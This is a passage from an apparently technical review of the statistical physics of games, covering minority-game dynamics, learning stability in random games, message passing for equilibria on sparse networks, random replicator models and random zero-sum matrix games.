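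These self-consistency conditions require the noise to have the statistics that a crowd of such players would produce, and the echo to use the response that such players would show. One way to solve them is to guess C and G, simulate many single players, measure C and G, and repeat until they stop changing. Another is to build the solution forwards in time, since the noise at any step depends only on earlier steps. Neither method requires simulating the whole crowd, so the results have no finite-size errors.

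### The minority game without an energy function

In *Generating Functional Analysis of the Dynamics of the Batch Minority Game*, Heimel and Coolen applied this approach to players who always use their higher-scoring table and update their scores only after seeing all the signals. The couplings are still symmetric, but the predictability H need not fall at each step because the players move in large simultaneous steps.

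Let q be the gap between a player's two scores divided by N, when a table gains −aA points per round, and let s = ±1 be the table in use. The effective single player obeys

$$q(t+1) = q(t) - \alpha\sum_{t'\le t}\big[(1+G)^{-1}\big]_{tt'}\,s(t') + \sqrt{\alpha}\;\eta(t).$$

G is a matrix of responses with one row and one column for each time step, and the inverse of 1 + G expands as 1 − G + G² − …. The 1 is the player's direct effect on attendance, −G is the other players' reaction against it, and G² is their reaction to that reaction. The noise represents attendance, and its variance at any time is 2σ²/N.

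If the game settles down, we can average the equation over a long time. The expansion then adds up to 1/(1 + χ), the same reduction of the player's own effect as in the replica and cavity calculations. The equations for Q, χ and the share of frozen players φ are also the same, and χ again becomes infinite at α = 0.3374. Heimel and Coolen's simulations with 4,000 players closely match the predicted Q and φ above this value of α.

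The dynamic approach also handles players who follow other decision rules. *Stochastic decision-making in the minority game* (Sherrington, Coolen and Heimel, 2002) compares two kinds of random choice. With the first kind, which includes the logit rule, mistakes become rare as the score gap grows, and the critical α stays at 0.3374. With the second, players pick the lower-scoring table with a fixed probability, however large the gap. The paper's formulas give a critical α of about 0.257 for 10% mistakes and 0.128 for 25%. A player who errs 10% of the time cannot have a mean choice beyond ±0.8, so making attendance unpredictable takes about 3.9 players per signal instead of 3.0.

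### Below the critical point

Below α = 0.3374 the long-time averages no longer have a unique solution, but the equation for the effective player still applies, and its first steps can be calculated exactly. Suppose all scores start level. In the first step everyone uses an arbitrary table, and the waste σ²/N is 1, as with coin tossing. After one update it is

| α | σ²/N after one update |
|---|---|
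| 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 27 |

This is the start of the crowding cycle. The players' joint correction reverses the sign of the initial imbalance and, when α is small, enlarges it by a factor of about 1/√(πα), or 5.6 at α = 0.01. The players reverse again in the next update.

Marsili and Challet describe this reversal for players who update after every round. Consider what happens between two appearances of the same signal, which are on average P rounds apart. If learning were smooth, a small disturbance in the players' response would be multiplied by

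$$1 - \beta\,(1-Q)\,\frac{(1+\sqrt\alpha)^2}{2\alpha}$$

in the worst case. At α = 0.1 and β = 0.1 this is about 0.23, and the disturbance dies out. Above β ≈ 0.26 it is below −1, so each response is the opposite of the last one and larger. The condition that Marsili and Challet print lacks the factor α and gives 2.6. In their simulations, a threshold calculated in this way lies just below the sharpness at which the waste stops rising, so it does mark a change, but the smooth state becomes unstable much earlier. The argument also ignores the noise and is only a rough guide.

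Whether the swings persist depends on the starting scores. Each signal can change the players' scores only in one fixed pattern, which depends on their tables. With P signals there are only P patterns, so if more than P players are still mixing, some combinations of their scores never change. In the earlier game of two players and one signal, for example, both players' score gaps change by the same amount, so the difference D between the gaps keeps its starting value. The players settle at opposite mean choices ±tanh(βD/4). The variance σ² is 2 when D = 0 and both players choose by coin toss, falls to 0.84 when βD = 4, and approaches 0 as D grows.

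Heimel and Coolen calculated the effect in a large crowd for very small α, when almost every player either keeps one table or switches at every update. Suppose every player starts with a score gap of q₀N points. The size of the swings must then satisfy approximately

$$S = \frac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\,e^{-q_0^2/S^2}, \qquad S^2 = \frac{\alpha\sigma^2}{N} .$$

A head start keeps some players out of the swings. This makes the swings smaller, which keeps out more players. At α = 0.01, σ²/N is about 32 without a head start, 22 at q₀ = 0.2 and 12 at q₀ = 0.242. Beyond 0.242 the equation has no solution, because no swing is large enough to sustain itself. Nearly everyone then stays with one table, and σ²/N is proportional to α. With a fixed number of signals, the total waste σ² therefore stops growing as more players join.

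With 1,000 players, the critical head start is 242 points. Simulations with 4,000 players are consistent with this value, but Heimel and Coolen could not test it below α = 0.0125 with the computers they had. The calculation ignores players who switch only occasionally and simplifies the early rounds, which it cannot follow exactly. The result still explains why earlier simulations disagreed about small α, since some researchers started all scores at zero and others gave their players strong preferences.

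With a large head start, the early rounds can also mislead. The players whose favourite table is the worse one start switching only after about 1/√α updates, and the others keep their favourite for at least about 1/α updates. At α = 0.01 these times are 10 and 100 updates, so a short simulation could miss the changes.

### When learners settle in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game

In the unbiased game, everyone choosing at random is always a fixed point. The test for replica symmetry also determines whether learners return to this point after a disturbance. If χ is a player's response to a steady push, each round of adjustment multiplies the mean square of small random disturbances by σ²χ², so the disturbances shrink if σ²χ² is below 1.

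Near m = 0, y is about 2m, and a player at rest satisfies 2λm = Γσ²χm + η. The response is therefore

$$\chi = \frac{1}{2\lambda-\Gamma\sigma^2\chi}.$$

At the stability limit χ = 1/σ, and substituting this gives 2λ = σ + Γσ, so

$$\lambda_c = \frac{(1+\Gamma)\,\sigma}{2}.$$

Learners settle if they forget faster than a limiting rate. For σ = 1, this rate is 1 at Γ = 1, 0.5 at Γ = 0 and 0 at Γ = −1, so any amount of forgetting is enough when every pair plays matching pennies.

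Chan and Galla confirm the formula with random matrix theory. Near the resting point, the matrix of gains 2J_ij drives the scores apart and forgetting pulls them back. In a large game, the eigenvalues of this matrix fill an ellipse in the complex plane, with its rightmost point at (1 + Γ)σ. The fastest disturbance therefore grows at the rate (1 + Γ)σ/2 − λ, which is zero at the same limit. One intermediate formula in the paper divides by 1 + Γ instead of multiplying, but the final result is correct. The rightmost eigenvalue is real, so the players drift away from the resting point instead of spiralling out.

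At Γ = −0.5 the limit is 0.25. Chan and Galla simulated one such game with 100 players and β ≈ 0.1. At λ = 0.3, where players lose 3% of their scores per round, all mean choices converge to zero. At λ = 0.1, with the same payoffs but only 1% lost per round, they keep fluctuating. The formulas agree:

| λ | χ | σ²χ² | Slowest disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.88 | shrinks by a factor e in about 200 rounds |
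| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | neither grows nor shrinks |
| 0.1 | 1.23 | 1.51 | grows by a factor e in about 67 rounds |

In this game, players with a memory longer than about 40 rounds never learn to play the equilibrium, because by the time they respond to what the other players did, those players have changed.

### One resting point, many, or none

Below the limit, what happens depends mainly on reciprocity. Chan and Galla simulated 20 games of 100 players for each combination of λ and Γ, with 40 starting points per game and up to 50,000 steps. They found three regimes:

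- When λ is above the limit, a game almost always has one resting point, which the players reach from every start.
- When λ is small and Γ is positive, the players usually come to rest, but the resting point depends on the start.
- When λ is small and Γ is negative, the players usually keep changing.

The theory gives only the edge of the regime with a single resting point. The division between the other two regimes comes from simulations and is gradual, with different games behaving differently at the same λ and Γ.

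It could also move in larger games. Garnier-Brun and colleagues numerically solved the equations of the effective single player for players who always take the better-scoring action. They found that players in an infinitely large crowd eventually lose all trace of their earlier arrangement unless Γ is above about 0.8. But with 128 players and a memory of ten rounds, some games came to rest even at Γ = 0. Equilibria are plentiful at any positive Γ, but players in a large crowd may take far too long to find one. If Chan and Galla's rule works similarly when λ is small, many of the games between Γ = 0 and 0.8 that came to rest with 100 players would keep changing with 10,000.

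Assuming that the effective player comes to rest gives equations for Q and χ whose solution at Γ = 1 is the replica-symmetric one. This assumption is unsafe below Γ = 1. At Γ = 0.99, Garnier-Brun and colleagues found that the value of Q from these equations clearly differed from their simulations with 256 players, while the full equation, solved through time, matched the simulations.

### Players with a bias

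Biases that favour one action change the resting point, because players no longer all choose at random. At Γ = −0.5 and λ = 0.5, small biases leave most mean choices close to zero. As the biases grow, the mean choices spread out until most players choose one of their two actions almost every time.

This makes learning more stable. A player with mean choice m responds to a small push by

$$\frac{1-m^2}{2\lambda-(1-m^2)\,\Gamma\sigma^2\chi},$$

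which is close to zero when m is near ±1. Learners settle if σ² times the average square of this response is below 1, so players with firm preferences help to stabilise the rest. At Γ = −0.5 and Δ = 0.5, Chan and Galla's simulated players settle at λ = 0.2, which is below the unbiased limit of 0.25, but not at 0.05. At Γ = 0, solving their equations with Δ = 0.5 puts the limit at about 0.28, compared with 0.5 without bias.

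In a large game, correlating the biases between the two members of a pair changes none of this. Each player's biases matter only through their sum, and the correlation between two players' sums shrinks like 1/N.

### Players who can stay out

Chan and Galla also studied a version in which players can abstain, following earlier work on the minority game. Some players, called speculators, have only one action and learn whether to use it or stay out by comparing their payoff from taking part with a fixed participation cost. The rest, called producers, always take part. Because producers never change, they act on speculators as a fixed bias whose variance is proportional to the producers' share of the players.

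Raising the participation cost makes learning more stable, since fewer speculators take part. Increasing the share of speculators from a low level makes learning less stable, because more of the players react. But in a competitive game with a moderate participation cost, learning becomes stable again when almost everyone is a speculator. With few producers left to profit from, most speculators stay out, and those who stay out hardly react to small changes. Simulations with 100 players at Γ = −0.5 and λ = 0.01 show the same return to stability.

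In the volatile regimes of both games, large changes in payoffs tend to come in bursts separated by quiet periods. Financial markets show a similar pattern, known as volatility clustering. Chan and Galla point out the pattern in plots of two simulated games but do not test it statistically, and payoffs in these games are not prices.

### Cycles and slowing down

Garnier-Brun and colleagues' players average past payoffs instead of adding them up. They also respond to what the others actually did, whereas Chan and Galla's players respond to the others' mean choices. With a long memory, this second difference disappears because the random part of the others' choices averages out. Garnier-Brun and colleagues' formulas for the critical noise then give the same limit as Chan and Galla's, once we convert the units.

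They also measure reciprocity by another parameter, ε, which runs from 0 for fully reciprocal couplings to 2 for matching pennies in every pair. The conversion is

$$\Gamma = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

It is far from a straight line. At ε = 0.5, Γ is still 0.8, so results that seem to cover a wide range of ε can cover a narrow range of Γ. For players who always take the better-scoring action, they found:

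| ε | Γ | Players react only to the last round | Players have a long memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | half of them switch every round | come to rest |
| 0.85 | 0.29 | irregular, with traces of a two-round cycle | keep changing in large crowds |
| 1 | 0 | chaotic | keep changing in large crowds |
| 1.5 | −0.8 | cycle of four rounds | longer cycles |

At Γ = 0 there is no echo, and the equation for the effective player can be solved exactly for a long memory. The correlation between the players' present and past choices eventually falls by a factor of e every 2.84 memory lengths, or about every 284 rounds if the players' memory is 100 rounds. With that memory, the players' choices are almost uncorrelated with their original ones after a few thousand rounds, even though nothing outside the game has changed.

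At strongly negative Γ, the players cycle. In simulations, the cycle length grows only like 1/√δ, where δ is the share of old scores the players lose per round, and the cycles are much shorter than the players' memory of 1/δ rounds. Garnier-Brun and colleagues could not derive this exactly, but two players of matching pennies show how a square root can arise. Forgetting pulls both scores towards zero, so a cycle in which the scores reach a size a shrinks by about a² each time around. Each player also notices the other's switch up to one round late and overshoots by about δ. The two effects balance when a is about √δ. Since the scores move by about δ per round, a full cycle then takes a few times 1/√δ rounds. At δ = 0.01 this is a few dozen rounds, compared with a memory of 100.

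These cycles depend on players always taking the better-scoring action. If choices are random enough, the players fall out of sync and the cycles fade. This fits Chan and Galla's result that, at Γ = −1, learners settle for any positive λ.

Near Γ = 1, a little randomness instead leads to aging, in which players stay near one arrangement for a time proportional to how long the game has already run. An arrangement found after 100,000 rounds lasts about ten times as long as one found after 10,000. In simulations with 256 players, Garnier-Brun and colleagues saw aging at Γ = 1 and Γ = 0.96. At Γ = 0.8 it had largely disappeared, and how fast players moved away from an arrangement depended mostly on the time since they were in it, not on the age of the game.

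## Sparse networks: solving one particular game

In the games so far, every player affects every other player by a small amount. But many people deal with only a few others, each of whom matters a lot. If a player has three neighbours with couplings of +1 or −1, the sum h_i can only be −3, −1, 1 or 3, so its distribution is far from a bell curve. When one neighbour switches, the sum changes by 2, so we can no longer treat responses as small corrections proportional to a susceptibility.

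The cavity method still works, but for a different reason. In a network without loops (a tree), removing a player splits the network into separate branches, one per neighbour, so the neighbours can't influence each other and are independent. Large random networks are nearly trees. With 10,000 players and three neighbours each, the shortest loop through a typical player has about 13 links. Removing that player leaves the neighbours about 11 links apart, so they are nearly independent if influence fades over that distance.

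### Counting equilibria on a tree

In the best-shot game, each player decides whether to buy something that neighbours can share, such as a ladder. Access to one ladder is worth more than it costs, but a second adds nothing, so players buy exactly when none of their neighbours does. In a pure equilibrium, no two neighbours both buy, and every player who doesn't buy has a neighbour who does.

To count these equilibria, cut the link between players i and j and look at i's branch. Leaving j's own choice aside, we count the arrangements in which everyone in the branch is content, in three groups:

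- B: player i buys.
- C: player i doesn't buy, and another neighbour does.
- U: player i doesn't buy and nobody else next to i does, so j has to.

These three numbers are the message from i to j. They follow from the messages that i receives from the other neighbours k:

$$B_{i\to j}=\prod_k (C_{k\to i}+U_{k\to i}),\qquad U_{i\to j}=\prod_k C_{k\to i},\qquad C_{i\to j}=\prod_k (B_{k\to i}+C_{k\to i})-\prod_k C_{k\to i}.$$

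If i buys, no k may buy, and i provides for all of them. If i doesn't buy, each k must either buy or have another neighbour who does. The cases where no k buys belong to U, so the last formula subtracts them. The counts multiply because the branches are independent.

Suppose players 1 and 2 are both neighbours of 3, player 3 is a neighbour of 4, and 4 is a neighbour of 5. Starting from the ends, the messages are:

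| Message | B | C | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 3 and 2 → 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 → 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 → 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Player 4 doesn't buy in C + U = 2 arrangements, so player 5 buys in those. In the one arrangement where player 4 buys, player 5 doesn't. The game therefore has three equilibria, with buyers {3, 5}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 2, 5}. Messages in the opposite direction give the same counts for the other players. Player 3, for example, buys in one of the three equilibria. A tree of 1,000 players needs 1,998 messages, whereas a full search would check 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

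We can also make the messages favour equilibria with fewer buyers by multiplying each B by a weight below 1. With a weight of 0.1 per buyer, {3, 5} counts 0.01 and the other two equilibria count 0.001 each, so {3, 5} gets 83% of the total.

Other games with two actions need four numbers per message, one for each combination of i's and j's actions. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) explains that all four are needed because whether i is content depends on all of i's neighbours at once. The best-shot game needs only three because two neighbours never both buy.

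### Mixed strategies

Computer scientists found a similar method independently. *Graphical Models for Game Theory* (Kearns, Littman and Singh 2013, dating from 2001) defines a graphical game as one in which each player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of their neighbours. Its algorithm for trees, TreeNash, also handles mixed strategies. Player U sends neighbour V a yes-or-no table showing, for every pair of mixed strategies u and v, whether U's branch has an equilibrium in which U plays u while V plays v. V combines the tables from such neighbours with V's own best responses and passes on a new table. The last player picks an entry marked yes, and the choices then travel back through the tree.

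In *Statistical physics approach to graphical games*, Ramezanpour, Realpe-Gomez and Zecchina (2011) point out that these tables are cavity messages that record only whether a number is zero. In the example above, the message from 3 to 4 would be yes, yes, no.

Mixed strategies form a continuum, so the players round them to a grid. How fine the grid must be depends on the number of neighbours but not on the number of players. For three neighbours and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula in Ortiz and Kearns's *Nash Propagation for Loopy Graphical Games* requires about 760 steps per player, though they add that a coarser grid may be enough in practice.

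Approximation matters here because exact mixed equilibria can be hard to compute even on trees. *Path Polymatrix Games are PPAD-hard* (2020) shows this for players arranged in a line. *Tight Inapproximability for Graphical Games* (2022) cites an earlier hardness proof for trees whose players have 20 actions each, and a polynomial-time algorithm for lines and rings of players with two actions. Ortiz and Irfan's *FPTAS for Mixed-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Tree Graphical Games and Their Generalizations* (2016) gives a method for trees that reaches any chosen accuracy in time polynomial in both the game's size and the accuracy, if the number of actions is bounded.

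### One network or a random family

The calculations for dense networks describe a typical game from a random family. Message passing runs on the actual network and gives each individual player's chance of buying.

This matters most when the network is small. Dall'Asta, Pin and Ramezanpour (2010), in *Optimal equilibria of the best shot game*, listed every equilibrium of a random network of 20 players with four neighbours each. The network has 128, with 4 to 8 buyers each and 6.1 on average. For the family of such networks, all messages are the same and the message equations reduce to three. Solving them gives about e^(0.2475N) equilibria, in which 31% of players buy. At N = 20 this is about 140 equilibria with 6.2 buyers, close to the actual numbers. But the paper reports that other 20-player networks generated the same way have completely different distributions, so the family's average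 would be a poor guide to any one of them.

In large networks the average is more useful. Dall'Asta, Pin and Ramezanpour (2009), in *Statistical Mechanics of maximal independent sets*, calculated the possible shares of buyers. With three neighbours each, their formulas give:

| Equilibrium | Share who buy |
|---|---|
| Cheapest | 26.4% |
| Most common kind | 35.2% |
| Reached by players who respond in turn | about 37.5% |
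| Most expensive | 45.8% |

Selfish players therefore buy about 40% more than necessary. The figures for the cheapest and most expensive equilibria assume replica symmetry. An algorithm can get close to the cheapest equilibrium by repeatedly running message passing and fixing the choice of the player with the clearest preference. In networks of 10,000 players, it found equilibria in which 26.7% of players buy.

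The 2010 paper also describes how a planner who knows nothing about the network could find the cheapest equilibrium. The planner pays a random non-buyer to buy, lets the others respond, and keeps the new equilibrium if it has no more buyers than the old one. If it has one more, the planner keeps it at step t with probability t^(−ε) and otherwise reverses the change. The paper proves that this procedure reaches the cheapest equilibrium as time goes to infinity if ε is small enough. For the 20-player network, the proof covers ε below 1/512. The chance of accepting an extra buyer would then fall to 10% only after more than 10⁵¹² steps, so the guarantee has no practical value, although a larger ε can give good results sooner.

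### Short loops

On a network with loops, players can still update their messages repeatedly until they stop changing. This is belief propagation, and it is exact only on trees. Rings of players show the error. In a ring, the best-shot messages settle at fixed values, and each extra player multiplies the estimated number of equilibria by 1.3247:

| Players in the ring | Equilibria | Estimate from messages |
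|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 17 | 16.6 |
| 20 | 277 | 277.0 |

In a ring of three, a player's two neighbours are also neighbours of each other, but the messages treat them as independent. The error is negligible once the ring has 20 players.

Yes-or-no tables can also miss a contradiction. Suppose player 2 wants to match player 1, player 3 wants to match player 2, and player 1 wants to differ from player 3. This game has no pure equilibrium. The tables record each of these conditions but still leave every player both choices, because the contradiction appears only when we follow the choices around the whole loop.

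NashProp, Ortiz and Kearns's algorithm for networks with loops, deals with this in two phases. In the first, players exchange tables until the tables stop changing. Ortiz and Kearns prove that this phase always ends and never discards an equilibrium. In the second, players take turns choosing strategies consistent with the tables, and they may have to backtrack when a loop produces a contradiction. Ortiz and Kearns ran the algorithm 3,000 times without backtracking on networks of 5 to 100 players, and only 3% of the runs failed.

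### Many groups of equilibria

Belief propagation can also fail on networks with only long loops, if the equilibria fall into many separate groups. Each player's message then depends on which group the rest of the network is in, and distant players are no longer independent. In the best-shot game with three neighbours, the 2009 paper found that the messages stop converging when more than 42.5% of players buy, although equilibria with more buyers exist. The test for this failure resembles the one for replica symmetry in dense games. A small error in one message produces an error Λ times as large in the next, and each message depends on K − 1 others when players have K neighbours, so random errors grow if (K − 1)Λ² exceeds 1.

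The remedy is one-step replica symmetry breaking, in which each link carries a distribution of messages over the groups of equilibria instead of a single message. Survey propagation is a simplified version that considers only the most numerous kind of group and assumes that some players make the same choice throughout a group. A survey gives the share of groups in which a neighbour's choice is fixed. Survey propagation is usually more useful than belief propagation when the equilibria are clearly separated into groups.

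The best-shot game doesn't meet this assumption. If one player switches, the responses reach no further than the neighbours' neighbours, so on networks with a bounded number of neighbours no player's choice is fixed throughout a group. Dall'Asta and his co-authors accordingly found that survey propagation gives unphysical counts here, and that a solver based on it performed about as well as one based on ordinary messages. The full one-step calculation found separate groups only near the equilibria with the fewest or the most contributors.

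### Random payoffs and shared incentives

Ramezanpour and colleagues studied networks in which every payoff is an independent random number. Large networks of this kind almost never have a pure equilibrium, because a single bad pair of neighbours is enough to rule one out. In a bad pair, one player wants to match the other, who wants to differ, whatever their other neighbours do. If every player has three neighbours, a given pair is bad with probability 2/4⁸, or about 1 in 33,000. If we divide a million players into 500,000 separate pairs of neighbours, the chance that none is bad is about 2 × 10⁻⁷. By contrast, most games with independent random payoffs have a pure equilibrium if each player's payoffs depend on everyone's choices.

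Cao, Sánchez and Zhang (2026), in *Network games with heterogeneous players*, prove that large random sparse networks also almost surely have no pure equilibrium when payoffs for matching or differing from neighbours vary between players. A pure equilibrium always exists if no player who wants to match is linked to one who wants to differ. Approximate equations for the players' learning suggest that play still settles when there are a few such links but oscillates when there are many. Lowering the reciprocity Γ has a similar effect in dense games.

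Ramezanpour and colleagues then adjusted the payoffs so that one randomly chosen arrangement was an equilibrium. This created exponentially many other equilibria, since small groups of players can often switch together and reach a new one. To find an equilibrium, they reinforced the messages, gradually biasing each player towards the choice that the messages already favoured. This found typical equilibria easily, but the one with the highest total payoff remained hard to find because replica symmetry breaks there.

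The network game can also include an incentive that depends on the whole crowd, hσ_i m, where σ_i is player i's choice and m is the average choice. A positive h rewards players for joining the majority and a negative h for joining the minority. Because everyone responds to the same m, we can fix m, solve the remaining network game with messages, and check that the solution has this average. If switching away from the best local response loses a player 1 in the network game, it gains them at most about 2|h| from the crowd incentive, so every equilibrium of the network game remains an equilibrium while |h| is below about 1/2. In simulations of a best-shot game with 10,000 players, simple best responses settled for positive h but not for negative h, whereas reinforced messages also found equilibria for some negative h.

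### Minority games in overlapping groups

Zhu and Meng (2026), in *Hypergraph Minority Game with Local Hyperedge Payoffs*, place each player in d groups of k members, with a separate minority game in every group. Each player uses one table for all their groups and adds up its scores across them. Players who learn slowly and treat the group totals as given reduce the sum of the groups' predictabilities. Two players are coupled only if they share a group, so the network is sparse when k and d are small.

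Zhu and Meng also write down cavity messages between players and groups, but they don't solve them. Instead, they derive a critical information ratio,

$$\alpha_c = \frac{2d(k-1)}{k^2},$$

which takes several approximations. They treat the noise in different players' scores as independent and of equal strength, replace every message by an average one, assume replica symmetry, and keep only the leading terms of the free energy.

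Zhu and Meng's own simulations don't support the formula. For d = 3 and k = 3, 5 and 11, the waste stayed close to the coin-tossing value at every α they tried, without the predicted sharp change. They suggest that the approximations or short simulations may be responsible.

A more likely reason is that α compares the number of signals with the whole population, but players react only to their own groups. With 1,000 players, 1,000 signals, k = 5 and d = 3, the other members' behaviour typically makes one of a player's tables better by about 0.15 points per round. Always using that table would lower its score by 3 points per round through the player's own effect. Mean choices therefore stay within about ±0.05, and players choose almost at random. At a fixed α, mean choices shrink further as the population grows, so no transition is possible. A transition would require a number of signals comparable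 to k/d.

Tyagi and colleagues report a different problem in their parallel minority game, where each player chooses between two sites. Play can freeze in states where nobody gains by switching alone, even though waste is far above its minimum.

### Connectivity and learning

If influence fades quickly with distance, a player's equilibrium behaviour depends almost entirely on the nearby network. *Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs* (2026) proves this for a class of games with a unique equilibrium and builds near-equilibria of the whole game from local calculations, with errors that shrink exponentially. *Potential Games on Unimodular Random Graphs* (2026) explains that sparse networks need their own mathematical tools because the standard limits for dense networks don't describe them.

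Having few neighbours can also help learners to settle. Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, study Q-learning, an algorithm in which each player keeps a running average of every action's payoff and chooses by the logit rule. The exploration rate T corresponds to 1/β. They prove that play converges to a unique resting point from any start if

$$T > \delta\,\rho .$$

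Here δ measures how much linked players' interests coincide, and ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix. If every player has K neighbours, ρ = K. For two-action games with couplings J_ij, δ is the largest value of 2|J_ij + J_ji|. For matching pennies, δ is zero, so any positive T is enough.

Suppose 200 players all want to match their neighbours, with couplings of 1. The condition is T > 796 if every player is linked to every other, but T > 12 if each has three neighbours. It is sufficient but not necessary, because learners already settle on m = 0 once T exceeds the sum of a player's couplings, as in the crowd with a uniform coupling. That sum is 199 in the first network and 3 in the second. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game, the threshold doesn't grow with the number of players, because the couplings shrink as players are added.

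In Leonte and colleagues' simulations, Q-learning converged with 200 players at low exploration rates if each had few neighbours. They contrast this with earlier work in which everyone interacted and learning failed to converge with as few as five players. Their theorems for random networks assume that every link carries the same game, so they don't cover couplings that differ from pair to pair. However, simulations of one game with varying payoffs also supported the conclusion.

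## Random payoffs between strategies

So far the players have differed from one another and have had only a few options each. Chan and Galla note that a game can also become complicated if a few players have many options. The payoffs of each option against every other are then random. In this section N is the number of options, and Γ is the correlation between the two sides' payoffs from the same encounter.

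When a player has only two options, dropping one means always using the other, but a player with hundreds can drop many and still mix the rest. The theory therefore also has to predict how many options remain in use.

### Types that grow with success

The simplest case comes from biology. A large population contains N types that meet in random pairs. Type i earns J_ij from meeting type j, and types that earn more than average become more common. Let x_i be type i's share of the population multiplied by N, so that the average x_i is 1. Then

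$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\Big(\sum_j J_{ij}x_j - 2u\,x_i - \theta\Big),$$

where θ is the population's average payoff and the payoffs J_ij have typical size 1/√N. The term 2ux_i is a penalty for being common. Sigurd Diederich and Manfred Opper introduced this random replicator model in 1989, and they call u the cooperation pressure because a large u makes many types coexist. With u = 0, the equation also describes a player who learns slowly by the logit rule and never forgets, if we read the types as that player's options.

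If Γ = 1, selection always raises the average payoff, so the replica method applies. For other values of Γ, Galla, in *Random replicators with asymmetric couplings*, uses the effective single player. Let h be what a type would earn if it were rare. Across types, h follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance q, the average of x². If the population settles, a type ends at

$$x = \frac{h-\theta}{2u-\Gamma\chi}\ \text{ if } h>\theta, \qquad x = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

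The term Γχ describes how a type's abundance feeds back on itself through the other types. The values of θ, q and χ follow from requiring that the average of x is 1, the average of x² is q, and the average response is χ.

The test for replica symmetry works here too. Small random differences between two copies of the population grow if f/(2u − Γχ)² exceeds 1, where f is the share of types that survive. By Galla's equations, this ratio reaches 1 exactly when θ = 0. Half of all types then have h above θ, so half survive, whatever the value of Γ. The critical pressure is

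$$u_c = \frac{1+\Gamma}{2\sqrt2}.$$

| Γ | Critical u | Survivors at u = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 84% |
| 0 | 0.35 | 96% |
| −1 | 0 | 99% |

Conflict between types preserves diversity. At Γ = 1, two types that do well against each other both grow and crowd out the rest. At Γ = −1, a type that grows also helps the types that beat it to grow. Above the critical pressure, Galla's simulations with 300 types agree almost perfectly with the theory.

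Below the critical point, the single equilibrium is lost. In *RSB in the Random Replicant Model*, Biscari and Parisi (1995) find that replica symmetry breaks for Γ = 1, and they solve the model approximately with one step of symmetry breaking. In *Phase-transition and 1/f noise in a game dynamic-model*, Opper and Diederich (1992) show that at the critical point the population's response to weak noise has a power spectrum inversely proportional to frequency, so slow fluctuations dominate. In *Replicator dynamics*, Opper and Diederich (1999) describe how, below that point, the population keeps changing irregularly and types that had almost died out can recover.

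The survival of a fixed share of types depends on types interacting in pairs. Galla's simulations suggest that when payoffs depend on three types at once, only a handful of types survive in some regimes, however many there were at the start.

### Zero-sum games with large tables

At Γ = −1 and u = 0, the replicator model describes a zero-sum game between two players with the same options, and at equilibrium each player uses half of them. *Matrix Games, Mixed Strategies, and Statistical Mechanics* (Berg and Engel, 1998) solves the more general game in which player X has N options, player Y has M, and Y pays X a random amount c_ij when X chooses option i and Y chooses option j.

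A mixed strategy for X guarantees a payoff v if it earns at least v against every option of Y:

$$\sum_i p_i\, c_{ij} \ge v \quad\text{for every } j,$$

where p_i is the probability of option i. The largest v that X can guarantee is the value of the game, and the strategy that achieves it is optimal. In this small example, X chooses the row:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 3 |
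| C | 4 | −2.5 |

If X plays A with probability p and B otherwise, X guarantees v as long as p lies between (1 + v)/4 and (3 − v)/4. This interval has length (1 − v)/2, so it shrinks to the single point p = 1/2 at v = 1. X cannot do better by using C, because if Y tosses a coin, C earns 0.75 while A and B earn 1.

Berg and Engel do the same with large payoff tables. They calculate the fraction of mixed strategies that guarantee a payoff of at least v, average its logarithm with replicas, and raise v until the fraction vanishes. At that point all replicas have the same strategy. Replica symmetry is a safe assumption here because a mixture of two strategies that both guarantee v also guarantees v, so these strategies form one connected region.

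If both players have the same number of options, the value is zero and each player uses half of them. The unused options need not be bad. Option C in the example has the highest payoff in the table, and no mixture of A and B beats it against both columns. X avoids it because its expected payoff against Y's optimal mixture is lower than that of the others. In large random tables, the probability that some other strategy beats a given option against every opposing option tends to zero.

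The player with more options has an advantage and uses a smaller share of them. Solving Berg and Engel's equations for N = 200 and M = 400, with payoffs of typical size 1, gives a value of −0.046 for X. X uses about 66% of its 200 options and Y about 33% of its 400, so each uses about 132. Berg and Engel's simulations with N = 200 agree well with their formulas. Berg and Engel also let payoffs within a row or column resemble each other. Some options are then good against nearly all of the opponent's options, and players concentrate on fewer options.

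Cosson and Massoulié (2026) confirm part of this without replicas. In *The value of random zero-sum games*, they prove that the value of an n × n game with normally distributed payoffs has a standard deviation of order 1/n. For n = 200, the standard deviation is at least 0.005. If X instead played all 200 options equally often, Y's best reply would win about 0.19 per round, so optimal play avoids nearly all of that loss.

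Jonasson proved that the share of options in use lies between 10% and 90% with high probability. Earlier simulations by Faris and Maier found numbers close to those from tossing a coin for each option. Brandl proved that in games where both players have the same options, as in rock-paper-scissors, every set with an odd number of options is equally likely to be the one in use, so on average half the options are used. For general payoff tables, the evidence for exactly one half still comes from replica calculations and simulations.

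Thomas Cover derived an exact formula for the advantage of having more options in 1966. If one player has m options and the other has n, the probability that the game's value favors the first player equals the probability of getting fewer than m heads in n + m − 1 fair coin tosses. With 120 options against 100, this is about 91%.

### Counting equilibria when interests overlap

If the game is not zero-sum, each player has a separate payoff table, and Γ measures how similar the two tables are. Berg and Weigt count the equilibria of such games in *Entropy and typical properties of Nash equilibria in two-player games*.

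The count at Γ = 0 needs only elementary probability. Suppose each player uses k of their N options. Y's probabilities must make X indifferent between X's k options, and these equations have one solution. All its probabilities are positive in about one case in 2^k. X's other N − k options must also earn less than those in use. Let t be the equilibrium payoff divided by the typical size of what an unused option earns. Each unused option then earns less with probability Φ(t), but a payoff as high as t has probability of only about e^(−kt²/2). The same conditions apply to Y. Multiplying by the number of ways to choose the options and adding up over k gives about e^(ΣN) equilibria, where

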